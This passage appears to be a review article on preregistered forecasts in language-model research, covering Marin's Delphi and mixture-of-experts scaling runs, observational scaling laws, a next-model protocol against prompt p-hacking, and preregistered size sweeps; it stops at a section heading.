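Marin published Delphi, a suite of models for studying scaling, in May 2026. Delphi includes a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model size and training settings, models trained with that recipe on budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs, and a scaling law that uses the smaller models to predict the larger ones. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one of the models, summarises the method.

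The suite uses the IsoFLOP design, with models of several sizes at each compute budget. The model on the card is one of the oversized ones, with 6.7 billion parameters but only seven billion training tokens, about one per parameter. The lowest losses at successive budgets form a curve that the team can extend to a larger budget. Marin kept its best-sized models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs out of the fit to test the curve on them.

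The recipe sets the hyperparameters by rule, which makes uneven tuning across sizes less likely. An optimizer called AdamH holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant, so nobody has to choose a weight decay. The learning rate falls as the amount of training text, T, grows, in proportion to

(T₀/T)^0.3

where T₀ is 2.5 billion tokens. For a run on 600 billion tokens, this factor cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of its value at T₀. The warm-up takes the first 10 percent of a run. This avoids the problem in Kaplan's experiments, where a warm-up of fixed length put the smallest models at a disadvantage.

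The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin registered a forecast of its final loss that was within 0.2 percent of the result and took 300 times less compute than the run. In 2024, Gadre's team had predicted the loss of a smaller model from experiments that also used 300 times less compute. Marin's forecast was for a larger run, and Marin recorded it before the result existed.

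The forecast's 0.2 percent error is small compared with the expected fall in loss. On the Chinchilla curve as Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it, increasing compute 300-fold to 10^23 FLOPs lowers the best possible loss from about 2.41 to 2.03. An error of 0.2 percent would be about 0.004, or 1 percent of that fall. Delphi used different data, so these figures are only a guide, but the forecast was clearly much better than assuming the loss would stay the same or roughly guessing the drop.

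The forecast is weaker evidence about whether Marin chose the best model size, because loss changes very little near its lowest point as model size varies. On the same corrected curve, a model twice the best size for 10^23 FLOPs would have a loss only 0.3 percent higher. A team could therefore forecast its loss almost perfectly while training a model that is much too large.

One accurate forecast also doesn't establish how accurate the next will be. Hall says Delphi's scaling laws can predict models 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent, but that figure comes from a single run. Some of the accuracy may be luck, since loss varies with the seed. Marin trained the held-out models with multiple seeds and published them, so readers can compare the error with the variation between seeds. Accuracy also depends on which runs are used in the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a follow-up,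 forecasts loss on mathematical text when Delphi models receive further training. Its forecasts got worse as larger runs were left out of the fit, and eventually the fit broke down.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Marin also forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, in two steps. The first predicts a soft metric from compute, such as the log-probability of the right option on a multiple-choice question. The second converts the soft metric into a hard one, such as accuracy. Meta had used a similar method for Llama 3.

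Marin needed the second step because, below about 10^21 FLOPs, its models' accuracy stayed near chance while their soft metrics improved. The models used to fit the law were all below that level, so their accuracy could not show when scores would start to rise. Marin instead fitted an S-shaped curve to models from outside the suite. A common form of such a curve is

accuracy = g + (u − g)/(1 + e^(−k(s − s₀)))

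where s is the soft metric, g is the score from guessing, u is the highest score the curve allows, s₀ is the midpoint and k determines the steepness.

A small error in the first step can become a large one in the second. If g is 25 percent, u is 95 percent and k is 5, an error of 0.05 in the forecast of s changes the predicted accuracy at the midpoint by about 4.4 points. The same error has little effect near the top or bottom of the curve. In tests by Hu and colleagues, forecasts from S-shaped curves were off by three to four points on average. Delphi's 0.2 percent error applies to loss, and nobody should expect the same precision for benchmark scores.

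The method also assumes that Delphi models convert probability into correct answers at the same rate as the outside models. Conflicting CoQA results from models trained on C4 and RedPajama suggest that this rate may depend on the training data. The choice of outside models is therefore another analyst decision that can change the forecast, so a registered benchmark forecast should name those models.

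Even a correct forecast of average loss can hide large differences between kinds of text. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs and tracked how the gaps between test sets changed with scale. The gaps between MMLU's academic subjects narrowed, while the gaps between regional varieties of English changed depending on each region's population. Someone who needs a model to work well on a particular kind of text would want a separate forecast for that kind of text.

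### Two mixture-of-experts runs

Delphi's models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Marin then applied its methods to mixtures of experts. The table lists the four large runs with registered forecasts or loss targets.

| Run | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Compute, in FLOPs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion (all) | 600 billion | 10^23 | Within 0.2% of forecast loss |
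| First large mixture of experts | 129 billion (16 billion) | 1 trillion | About 10^23 | Within 1% of forecast loss |
| Snowball | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | About 1.2 × 10^23 | Within 1% of target loss |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | About 2.5 × 10^24 | Finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 |

Marin registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for the 129-billion-parameter model, according to a post by Liang reproduced in Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). Backlist's summary says the final loss was lower than forecast, and Hall puts it within 1 percent of the prediction. Together, these accounts imply a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

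A loss below the forecast is still a forecasting error, even though it benefits the model's users. If a lower loss counted as a success, a team could guarantee success by registering a pessimistic number. A fair score treats errors in both directions alike and uses a margin that the team fixed in advance, like the one in van Miltenburg's form for reproductions. For example, a team could register a forecast of 2.25 for the loss, with a 90 percent chance that the result falls between 2.23 and 2.27. After several runs, readers could check whether about 90 percent of the results fell inside the stated ranges.

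A 1 percent error matters because lowering the loss by 1 percent at 10^23 FLOPs takes about 1.7 times as much compute on the corrected Chinchilla curve and about 1.2 times as much on Kaplan's. Both curves describe dense models, so they give only a rough estimate of the effect for a mixture-of-experts model.

Hall also reports that the new recipe gave a 6.7-fold theoretical speed-up over Delphi's, or 3.6-fold on the chips Marin used. The realised gain is smaller because the chips use a smaller share of their capacity for useful arithmetic when training a mixture of experts. The theoretical figure depends on extrapolating Delphi's curve past its largest model, because a dense run with 6.7 times the compute would be much larger than any in Delphi. The recipe also changed more than one thing, so the gain can't be attributed to any single change.

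Snowball, the second mixture of experts, trained on about 5,000 tokens per active parameter. Developers often train a small model for longer than is compute-optimal because it takes less compute to run afterwards than a larger one. Snowball tested Marin's forecasts under very different conditions from Delphi's. Dial reports that neither Snowball nor the 129-billion-parameter run had any loss spikes. The two runs' losses are not comparable because Snowball's training data contained more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text.

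*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) compares Snowball with Marin's older 32-billion-parameter model on the set of benchmarks Marin published when it launched the older model. Snowball did better with a tenth of the compute. Because Marin had chosen the benchmarks for an earlier release, the team could not pick benchmarks that happened to favour Snowball.

### The 535-billion-parameter run

In August 2026 Marin started its largest run, which used more than 20 times the compute of either of its earlier mixture-of-experts runs. Jensen Huang's family foundation paid for the computing time. The run's GitHub issue lists the architecture, data and predicted loss, and anyone could watch the loss live.

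Marin made its forecast with a scaling ladder, a series of progressively larger models trained with the recipe planned for the full run. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the ladder runs were 300 times smaller than the full run, which would be about 8 × 10^21 FLOPs of compute. The forecast is a score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from hundreds of sources. A fixed benchmark suits this run better than training loss, which shifts whenever the team changes the training data.

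Hyperparameters again came from a formula:

Adam learning rate = 0.087571 · T^−0.3461 · h^−0.3448 · √b

Here T is the number of training tokens, h is the width of the model's layers and b is the number of tokens per step. The learning rate for MuonH, the version of Muon that trains most of the model's weights, is 13/3 times as high. With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per step, the formula gives learning rates of about 0.0008 for Adam and 0.0033 for MuonH. The 32-billion-parameter model relied on guesswork instead.

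The team made many decisions before it registered anything. It first planned a model with 360 billion parameters, the largest it could train efficiently on a single rack of GPUs. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) explains how the team reached 535 billion by keeping each expert's weights on particular GPUs and sending tokens to those GPUs. In the initial version, each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, and the system dropped the assignments of tokens to experts that exceeded the limit, about 3.4 percent of the total.

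Dial also spent the weeks before launch looking for faults. One test showed that the planned learning rate for the embedding layer, which had looked safe, was close to a dangerous level. At that rate, the largest spike in the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update, was about six times the median. Raising the rate by 20 percent produced spikes of about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40 percent produced spikes of about 700 times. The team changed how it trained that layer. In a rarer fault, a calculation split across GPUs went wrong in about one run in ten, and only about one step in 10,000.

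All this is good engineering and doesn't make the forecast less valid, but it limits what a correct forecast shows about training in general. Dial writes that registration means something only if the team launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. He wanted any major departure from the two earlier runs to bring enough benefit to justify losing their evidence of stability. The forecast applies to a recipe the team chose partly because it was easy to forecast, so a laboratory that tries a riskier design should expect larger forecast errors.

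### Changes during the run

Open Athena announced in advance that the Marin team would change the plan during training to keep improving the model, so the forecast would be a lower bound on performance, or an upper bound on loss. The announcement did not list the possible changes or the expected benefit of each.

Dial's public chart of the full run shows when each of five changes happened. The team switched to a more flexible way of sending tokens between GPUs, updated the data mix, and moved to a second phase of data. They also twice extended the length of text the model sees at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. These extensions look like planned stages, since developers usually train on long texts late in a run, and Snowball also had an extension. The number of tokens per step stayed constant throughout, unlike in the 32-billion-parameter run.

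The lower bound makes the forecast harder to test. The forecast failed if the final Paloma loss is above it, but if the loss is below it, the changes may have helped, the original forecast may have been too pessimistic, or both. A team forecasting its own run can also steer the run toward the target, which someone forecasting another developer's model cannot do.

Marin could separate these explanations without a second full run. The ladder models show how loss changes throughout training, so the team could register the expected loss at several points and score the forecast just before the first change. Before making each change, the team could use small runs to estimate its effect and register a revised forecast. The original forecast would stay on record, so readers could see how much of the final difference the team had expected.

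Two weeks after launch, Hall reported that the run was in line with predictions and had needed little intervention. Pretraining finished on 5 November, ahead of the announced date of 1 December. The early finish shows that Marin could carry out a very large run on schedule, but not that the registered forecast was accurate. That depends on the final Paloma score and on how much the five changes contributed to it.

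### What loss forecasts can show about a technique

A forecast for one recipe tests whether that recipe's curve continues as expected, but testing whether a technique still helps at large scale requires a comparison run without it. The 535-billion-parameter model combines MuonH with more than a dozen other design choices, and Marin did not train another model of that size with any one of them removed.

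The size of a typical forecasting error also matters. The table shows how much several compute savings would lower the loss at 10^23 FLOPs, first on the corrected Chinchilla curve and then on Kaplan's.

| Compute saving | Lower loss, with a floor | Lower loss, without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.4 times | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 6.7 times | 3.0% | 9% |

Researchers disagree about whether Muon's saving at around a billion parameters is closer to 1.1 or 1.4 times. On the curve with a floor, either saving would change the loss by no more than the 1 percent error that Marin reports for its mixtures of experts. The final loss could therefore match the forecast to within 1 percent even if one such technique in a recipe lost its whole benefit at the largest size. Losing a 6.7-fold saving would push the error above 1 percent.

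Even a perfect forecast of a large run's final loss would not show that a technique helps at that scale. If the technique's advantage shrinks steadily as the models in a ladder grow, the curve fitted to the ladder already reflects this, so it can predict the final loss exactly even if the technique contributes nothing to the large run.

A team that wanted to test the technique could train a second ladder without it, tune both equally and register the predicted gap between them. It would then need at least one pair of large runs to check the prediction. Two runs at 10^23 FLOPs each would together use about 8 percent of the compute of Marin's largest run. The team would still have to extrapolate 25-fold to reach the scale of that run, but it would learn whether the advantage held well beyond the models used to choose the recipe.

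## Predictions registered about models not yet released

Unreleased models are useful for registration because outsiders cannot try their analysis on a model before its release. Anyone can query a public model, so a dated plan for studying one doesn't prove that the researchers wrote the plan before seeing results. Outsiders also have no influence over an unreleased model, whereas a laboratory that forecasts its own training run can still adjust the run.

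### Forecasting scores from other scores

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models, but they can test the hundreds that others have published. Those models vary widely in how well they perform for a given amount of training compute, so a single curve of score against compute fits them badly. In the data collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM scored 31 percent on MMLU, while Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters and about a seventeenth of the training compute, scored 58 percent.

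Ruan and his colleagues therefore replaced compute with measures of capability. They took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few weighted sums of the scores can capture most of the differences between models. They found these sums with principal component analysis. The first sum, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 percent. The second mainly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third programming. Within a family of similarly trained models, the first sum rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

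To predict a harder task, the team usually fitted

Y = 1/(1 + e^−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃))

where Y is the score on that task, from 0 to 1, S₁ to S₃ are the three sums, and α and the βs are constants. They normally fitted the curve to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then checked it on 30 that had used more.

That check was weaker than it looks, because the team already had results for all 77 models when it made its choices. For arithmetic tasks, for example, it cut the compute limit to a quarter after finding that many models below the usual limit already had near-perfect scores. In May 2024 the team therefore registered 11 finished formulas in the paper and promised to test them on new models four months later. The formula for Word Unscramble, in which a model has to rearrange jumbled letters into a word, was

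ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = 2.00 · log₁₀(C) − 6.11

Here C is the compute, in units of 10^21 FLOPs, that a Llama 2 model would need to match the new model's capabilities. The team had specified every constant in the formula, so it had nothing left to adjust. The formula gives 9 percent for a model equivalent to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, 43 percent for one equivalent to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 85 percent after another tenfold increase in compute.

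By 1 September 2024, Ruan and colleagues had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open models. Four of the formulas covered tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had listed as emergent, and the team reports that all four accurately predicted the new models' performance. Another five covered prompting methods, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning. The team calls its forecasts for these methods reasonable, but slightly off when the prompt did not ask for reasoning. It does not appear to have reported new results for the last two formulas, which predict how well models carry out multi-step tasks as agents.

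The results on emergent tasks are good evidence that those jumps were more predictable than they had seemed. But the team did not register a margin of error, so nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a failure. It also compared its forecasts with ones based only on training compute. That is a weak baseline because it uses nothing measured on the new model itself, while the registered formulas use the model's own scores on up to eight benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the method can't predict anything about a new family until someone has run those benchmarks. The formulas therefore forecast how well a model with Llama 3.1 405B's benchmark scores would do on other tasks, not how capable Llama 3.1 405B would be.

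The September update also covers three harder benchmarks, but these results are exploratory because the team fitted new curves, chose a separate compute limit for each benchmark, and left out three others from the same leaderboard. The team gave sensible reasons, such as existing models scoring near chance.

### Tests of the method since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a later test of the 11 formulas themselves. Other researchers have tested the method with new fits.

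Pimpale and colleagues fitted curves to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they predicted from the first principal component of benchmark scores, 10.2 when they used training compute, and 14.6 when they used release date.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicts that by January 2026 agents will solve 54 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with a simple setup and 87 percent with the best available one. Elsewhere the paper gives 55 and 85 percent, a small discrepancy that would have to be resolved in a registration. The forecasts are based on release dates because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods, so even a perfect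 forecast from release dates would not test a claim about scale.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the component method across tasks instead of over time. Using 4,395 public models, Kearns predicted scores on each of 19 reasoning tasks from scores on the other 18. The average squared error was 1.47 with the component method and 3.56 with parameter count alone. A new method by Kearns reached 1.16, but its advantage over the component method was not statistically significant. The first component also rose with parameter count, so what Ruan and colleagues call general capability may partly measure size.

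Relationships between compute and benchmark scores go out of date faster on some tasks than on others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that 98 percent of models built with a given amount of compute should not exceed. They fitted this limit to models from one period and counted how many from the next period exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On hard mathematics problems, too many new models exceeded it.

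In a separate fit based on model size, the estimated limit for 13-billion-parameter models on those mathematics problems rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. A registered formula predicting mathematics scores from size would therefore have failed badly, even if it had been accurate at first. Ruan's formulas may last longer because they start from benchmark scores, which reflect better training as well as size.

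### Registering an analysis for the next model

Many researchers now use language models in studies in other fields, for example to label thousands of texts. They can reword the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want, which is a form of p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result). Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop their procedure using current models, register it with rules for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They expect that a prompt tuned to get a misleading result from one model will often fail to get it from the next.

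Testing this required questions with known answers. In one task, models had to say whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share written by AI was presumably zero. In the other task, models saw 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair from one person on consecutive days, and had to say which day had fewer calories. Across the full dataset, the second day was lower half the time.

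They wrote 11 configurations that a researcher looking for an effect might try. Some changed the prompt, for instance by adding worked examples or a hint that polished writing suggests AI. Others changed the randomness of the model's answers or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as producing a false result if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53 percent of the pairs.

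The team ran all 11 on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and registered its plan on 25 March 2026. Eligible models had to be newly released, general conversational models from the same four companies, available through OpenRouter, a service offering many developers' models. The plan excluded small versions and models built for special purposes such as coding. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, was released six days after the plan was registered. In an exploratory follow-up, the team repeated the analysis on five later releases: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.3.

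| Comparison | False results | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, all 20 models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all 20 models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered test, both tasks, GPT 5.4 to Grok 4.20 | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The registered test is small. All seven false results come from GPT 5.4, which came out shortly before the registration and was not on its list of pilot models. The timing doesn't seem to have helped the protocol. GPT 5.3 Chat, the previous release, produced five false results, and none of them recurred on Grok 4.20.

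More seriously, many of the false results may have been noise. With 100 pairs, a result needs to reach 59 percent to be significant in a one-sided test. The team set the threshold at 53 percent to detect small shifts, but a fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31 percent of trials.

The published scores show that, in the food task, searching old models for a misleading configuration gave a researcher almost no advantage on the next model. Of the 184 usable scores, 44 (24 percent) were false results, and a configuration that had produced a false result on one model did so again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27 percent). The search did help in the review task, where only 12 percent of all usable scores were false results but 26 percent of the configurations that had misled one model also misled the next.

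Two of the configurations show how noisy the food scores are. Both use the same prompt at temperature zero and differ only in a setting that limits which tokens the model can sample. That setting should have no effect at temperature zero. Yet five of seven false results recurred on the next model with one configuration, and none of five did with the other.

The results on Grok 4.20 are the strongest argument for the protocol. Five of them were false, and four of those came from configurations that had not given false results on GPT 5.4 for the same task. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 and then tried all 11 configurations would have found a false result to report. Registering a single configuration in advance prevents this search. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that gave a false result.

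Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who tries to exploit the registration rules. If the researcher registers the configuration that worked best on the latest model, or most often in the past, at least 60 percent of false results still disappear. If the plan allows only one company's models, at least half disappear, though some of these comparisons include very few cases.

A safeguard must also allow real effects to be detected. The team resampled the food diaries so that the second day was lower in 55 to 95 percent of pairs. Tests on the next model detected the effect about as often as repeat tests on the original model. The wait for the next eligible release is short, with an average of 14.5 days and a median of about ten.

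### The template and the rule for abandoning a model

The template adapts the form used by the registration service AsPredicted.

| Field | What the researcher records |
|---|---|
| 1. Data collected? | None from the confirmatory model, which is not yet released |
| 2. Hypothesis | The expected effect, the eligible models and the rule for choosing among them |
| 3. Dependent variable | An exact formula, and what counts as a valid output |
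| 4. Conditions | The full prompt, randomness settings, length limits, and single or batched items |
| 5. Analyses | The statistical tests and how to interpret them |
| 6. Exclusions | How to treat invalid outputs, and when to abandon the model |
| 7. Sample size | The number of items, and the name and version of the dataset |
| 8. Other | Follow-up models, and what to do about new model families or withdrawn models |

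Field 2 has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest limits on price, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum rate of invalid outputs. They describe their own eligible models as "mid-tier", which readers could interpret differently, although their list of exclusions is more specific.

Field 6 includes the rule for abandoning a model. Sometimes a new model can't follow the required format, and the researcher needs to be able to move on to the next one. Without a fixed rule, the researcher could dismiss a model because its answers were unwelcome. Thomas and colleagues reran each invalid output once and dropped it if it failed again. If more than half of a model's outputs were invalid, they discarded the result and used the next eligible model.

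Allowing half the answers to be missing is generous. The highest score in the food task, 62.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is based on only 62 valid answers, 39 of them correct. If the missing answers mostly concern one kind of diary, the remaining ones are not a fair sample. But a stricter limit would let researchers drop more models. Someone who knew that one company's models often break a certain format could require that format and expect to exclude them.

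Researchers could also register many configurations privately and later reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and they suggest a public registry of all such analyses.

### Plans for experiments on AI agents

Researchers using Vaccaro's template instead name an exact model version, usually of a model that already exists. They also record the exact prompts, randomness settings, random seeds, and limits on tokens, time and retries. They add the date of access for a model used over the internet, or the exact checkpoint and any compression of the weights for a downloaded model.

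Giving an agent more tokens, turns or tool calls can change its strategy as well as its average score, so a researcher could create a difference between two conditions by setting a higher limit for one of them. If another language model grades the answers, the plan also specifies that model's version and instructions.

Researchers using this template have to confirm that they have not yet collected data. If the model already exists, readers have to trust them, because a trial run takes seconds and leaves no public trace. The next-model rule makes that trust unnecessary, at least for researchers outside the company that makes the model. However, under this rule the model being tested depends on what is released next, whereas naming an exact version settles which model the claim is about. A study could use Vaccaro's fields for the prompts and pilot history and the next-model rule for the confirmatory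 run.

Vaccaro also suggests registering a multiverse analysis when no single analysis is obviously right. The plan would specify how to combine the results, such as by pooling them or reporting the worst case. She wants conferences and journals to ask authors whether they registered their studies and, if not, why. She also wants funders to consider making registration a condition of grants, as some do for clinical trials.

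### What an unreleased model can't settle

An unreleased model may already be trained. A model released six days after a registration almost certainly existed when the researchers wrote their plan. This doesn't matter for academics without access, but the developer's employees and outside testers with early access could already have tried the analysis. A plan should therefore state whether anyone on the team had access to unreleased models.

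Developers also decide which models the public sees. Suppose a registered curve predicts that scores will keep rising, and a company trains a larger model that scores lower than predicted. If the company keeps that model private, the public won't see the evidence against the prediction. This is the file drawer problem with models instead of papers, and registering the prediction doesn't prevent it.

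Test questions may leak into training data between the registration and the release. The 2020 peer reviews come from a public dataset, so a newer model might have learned to recognise them. It could then correctly call them human, and a false result would disappear for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Leaks are hard to rule out afterwards. Zhang and colleagues looked for them by comparing 90 models on AIME 2025, a mathematics test newer than some of the models, and on an older mathematics test. Models released after AIME 2025 did slightly better on it than their scores on the older test predicted. The difference was not significant (p = 0.15), but the team could not rule out a modest leak.

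The main obstacle to testing claims about scale is that developers often keep model sizes secret. Without the sizes of GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20, outside researchers cannot tell which is larger. The next-model protocol can show whether a finding holds for another model, but not whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

Even when developers publish model sizes, a new release changes much more than size. In Ruan's data, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 66 percent on MMLU and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 44 percent. But Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on two trillion, and the models differed in other ways too. A team that had registered a prediction about the effect of size could not use such a comparison to test it.

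Researchers could register a prediction about the next open model family released in several sizes, all trained on similar data, but they would still depend on the few sizes the developer chose to release. Ruan and colleagues estimate that forecasting from compute within one family usually takes at least five models, and most open families have only three to five. They tried it with Qwen1.5 and OPT, which have seven and eight sizes in the paper's data, and the forecasts for each family were accurate on one task and wrong on another.

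## Pre-registered sweeps over model size in 2026 papers

Few open model families have enough sizes for a pre-registered test of a size trend, but researchers can register a whole sweep and then train the small models themselves. Cacioli (2026) did this with 45 language models in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, using one consumer graphics card for about 31 hours.

### A registered grid of 45 models

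Cacioli studied mutual exclusivity, a bias that helps children learn words. A child who sees a dog and an unfamiliar object and hears "look at the dax!" tends to assume that "dax" means the unfamiliar object, because the dog already has a name. To find out whether models that learn only from text develop this bias, Cacioli trained them on about four million words of speech addressed to American children.

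In the main test, a model reads "there is a cup and a book. that is a cup. this is a" and predicts the next word. Mutual exclusivity should make "cup" less likely, since the first object already has that name. In a pilot with one model, naming the object made its name more likely.

After the pilot, Cacioli registered four hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, along with their statistical tests, thresholds and the training grid. The grid had three model sizes (2.9, 8.9 and 33.5 million parameters), three lengths of training (5, 10 and 20 passes through the text) and five seeds for each of the nine combinations.

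| Registered hypothesis | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object makes its name more likely to come next | True in a significant majority of trials, in all nine combinations | Met (85 to 100 percent of trials) |
| Invented words produce an apparent bias even without a familiar object in the text | At least as strong as in the full test, in all nine | Met |
| Every repetition of the name strengthens the effect | True in more than half of trials, in all nine | Missed in one (48 percent) |
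| No combination shows mutual exclusivity | Follows from the first hypothesis | Met |

Cacioli calls the third hypothesis partially confirmed, but it failed the registered criterion because the largest models with the longest training showed a strict increase in only 12 of 25 trials. The average effect still grew with repetition in all nine combinations. The fourth hypothesis adds no separate evidence, since it had to hold if the first did.

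The second hypothesis needed at least five seeds to pass. With five pairs of results, the smallest p-value the registered test can give is 1/32, or 0.031, so all five seeds had to agree. With four seeds, the minimum would have been 0.0625. The p-values for the first hypothesis, all below 10^-12, overstate the evidence because the 100 trials in each combination reuse the same 20 test items.

In one minor disclosed deviation, the vocabulary made the models somewhat larger than Cacioli's estimates of about 2, 7 and 30 million parameters. All 45 runs finished normally, and Cacioli excluded none.

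The registered hypotheses concern effects that hold at every model size. None predicts how the repetition effect changes with size, and Cacioli labels the analysis of that change exploratory. The table gives the effect's strength in natural-log units.

| Parameters | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| 8.9 million | 1.46 | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| 33.5 million | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.58 |

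After 5 passes, the effect is about as strong in the largest models as in the smallest. After 20 passes, it is 61 percent weaker in the largest models than in the smallest. A researcher who trained every model for the same number of passes could therefore have reported either that the effect holds with scale or that it shrinks, depending on the number chosen. Because Cacioli registered the whole grid, readers would have noticed if the results for either number of passes were missing.

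The plan did not specify which curve to extrapolate. Cacioli related the effect to perplexity (the exponential of the loss), which was 15.2 for the best models. Extrapolating a straight line gives an effect of 0.50 at a perplexity of 1, which would mean perfect prediction. A line against the logarithm of perplexity fits better and reaches zero at a perplexity of 5.7. Cacioli argues that a model could reach 5.7 only by memorising the text, and concludes that the effect levels off above zero. That conclusion may be right, but the better-fitting curve does not show the effect levelling off.

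### Predictions that failed or stayed undecided

Researchers can also register a sweep over models that others have already trained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Plato to Aristotle* to examine the idea that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The usual test compares how a vision model represents a set of images with how a language model represents their captions. An earlier study had found that one similarity measure, which compares the distances between all items, no longer grew much with model size once it was corrected for chance.

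Shi and colleagues were suspicious of the correction, which subtracts a chance level from the best match between any two layers. That chance level can grow with model size. They measured the trend in four families as the rank correlation between similarity and language-model size, where 1 means similarity rises with every increase in size.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
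|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Shi and colleagues registered their confirmatory test on Pythia, predicting that the correction would lower the trend by at least 0.10. The trend fell by only 0.04, so the prediction failed. Without Pythia, the paper would have shown a large drop in every family. They explain that raw similarity grew faster than the chance level in Pythia, which fits their theory but doesn't make the prediction correct.

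The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each cover three model sizes. Three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend has a p-value of at least 1/6. Five sizes can be ordered in 120 ways, which lowers that minimum to 1/120.

A routine processing choice also reversed the trend at the middle layers of BLOOMZ. After the chance level was subtracted, the trend was 0.70 with the original research's processing and −1.00 with simpler scaling. The team had registered the simpler version as a secondary analysis, so readers could expect to see both results.

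An appendix lists every registered prediction with its outcome, including the failures. Two predictions about how similarity changes with the number of test items remained undecided. The team did not run one registered test because every method for estimating one of its inputs failed a preliminary check. It reported the related results as plain measurements.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model's account of how it would behave, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, is really about that model. They divided their evaluations into development and test sets. After seeing the development results, but before scoring any predictions on the test set, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, each tied to a number. They used fixed rules to turn the development results into bounds, for example by adding 0.10 to get an upper limit.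 They also drafted the wording they would use if a claim failed, then scored the test set once.

Nine of the 13 outcomes held as written, one held partly and three did not. One failure concerned a method that uses a model's behaviour in invented scenarios to predict its behaviour in the real evaluation. Showing the real questions to the scenario writer raised the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour by 0.22 on the development set, but changed it by −0.01 on the test set. In another failure, signs of self-knowledge on two evaluations disappeared on the second set of data.

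The third failure was about scale. Blandfort and Pawar expected that frontier models would not beat smaller ones at describing themselves by more than 0.05 in correlation. The estimated advantage was 0.02, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a substantial improvement remained possible. They therefore weakened the claim to a null result, although a heading in their introduction still reads "Scale does not change this." The frontier and smaller models also differ in much more than size.

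The success rate partly reflects how easy the targets were. One target was a correlation of at most 0.17 for direct self-description, and the result was 0.03. Others were tighter, such as a limit of 0.12 where the result was 0.105.

### How each team dated its plan

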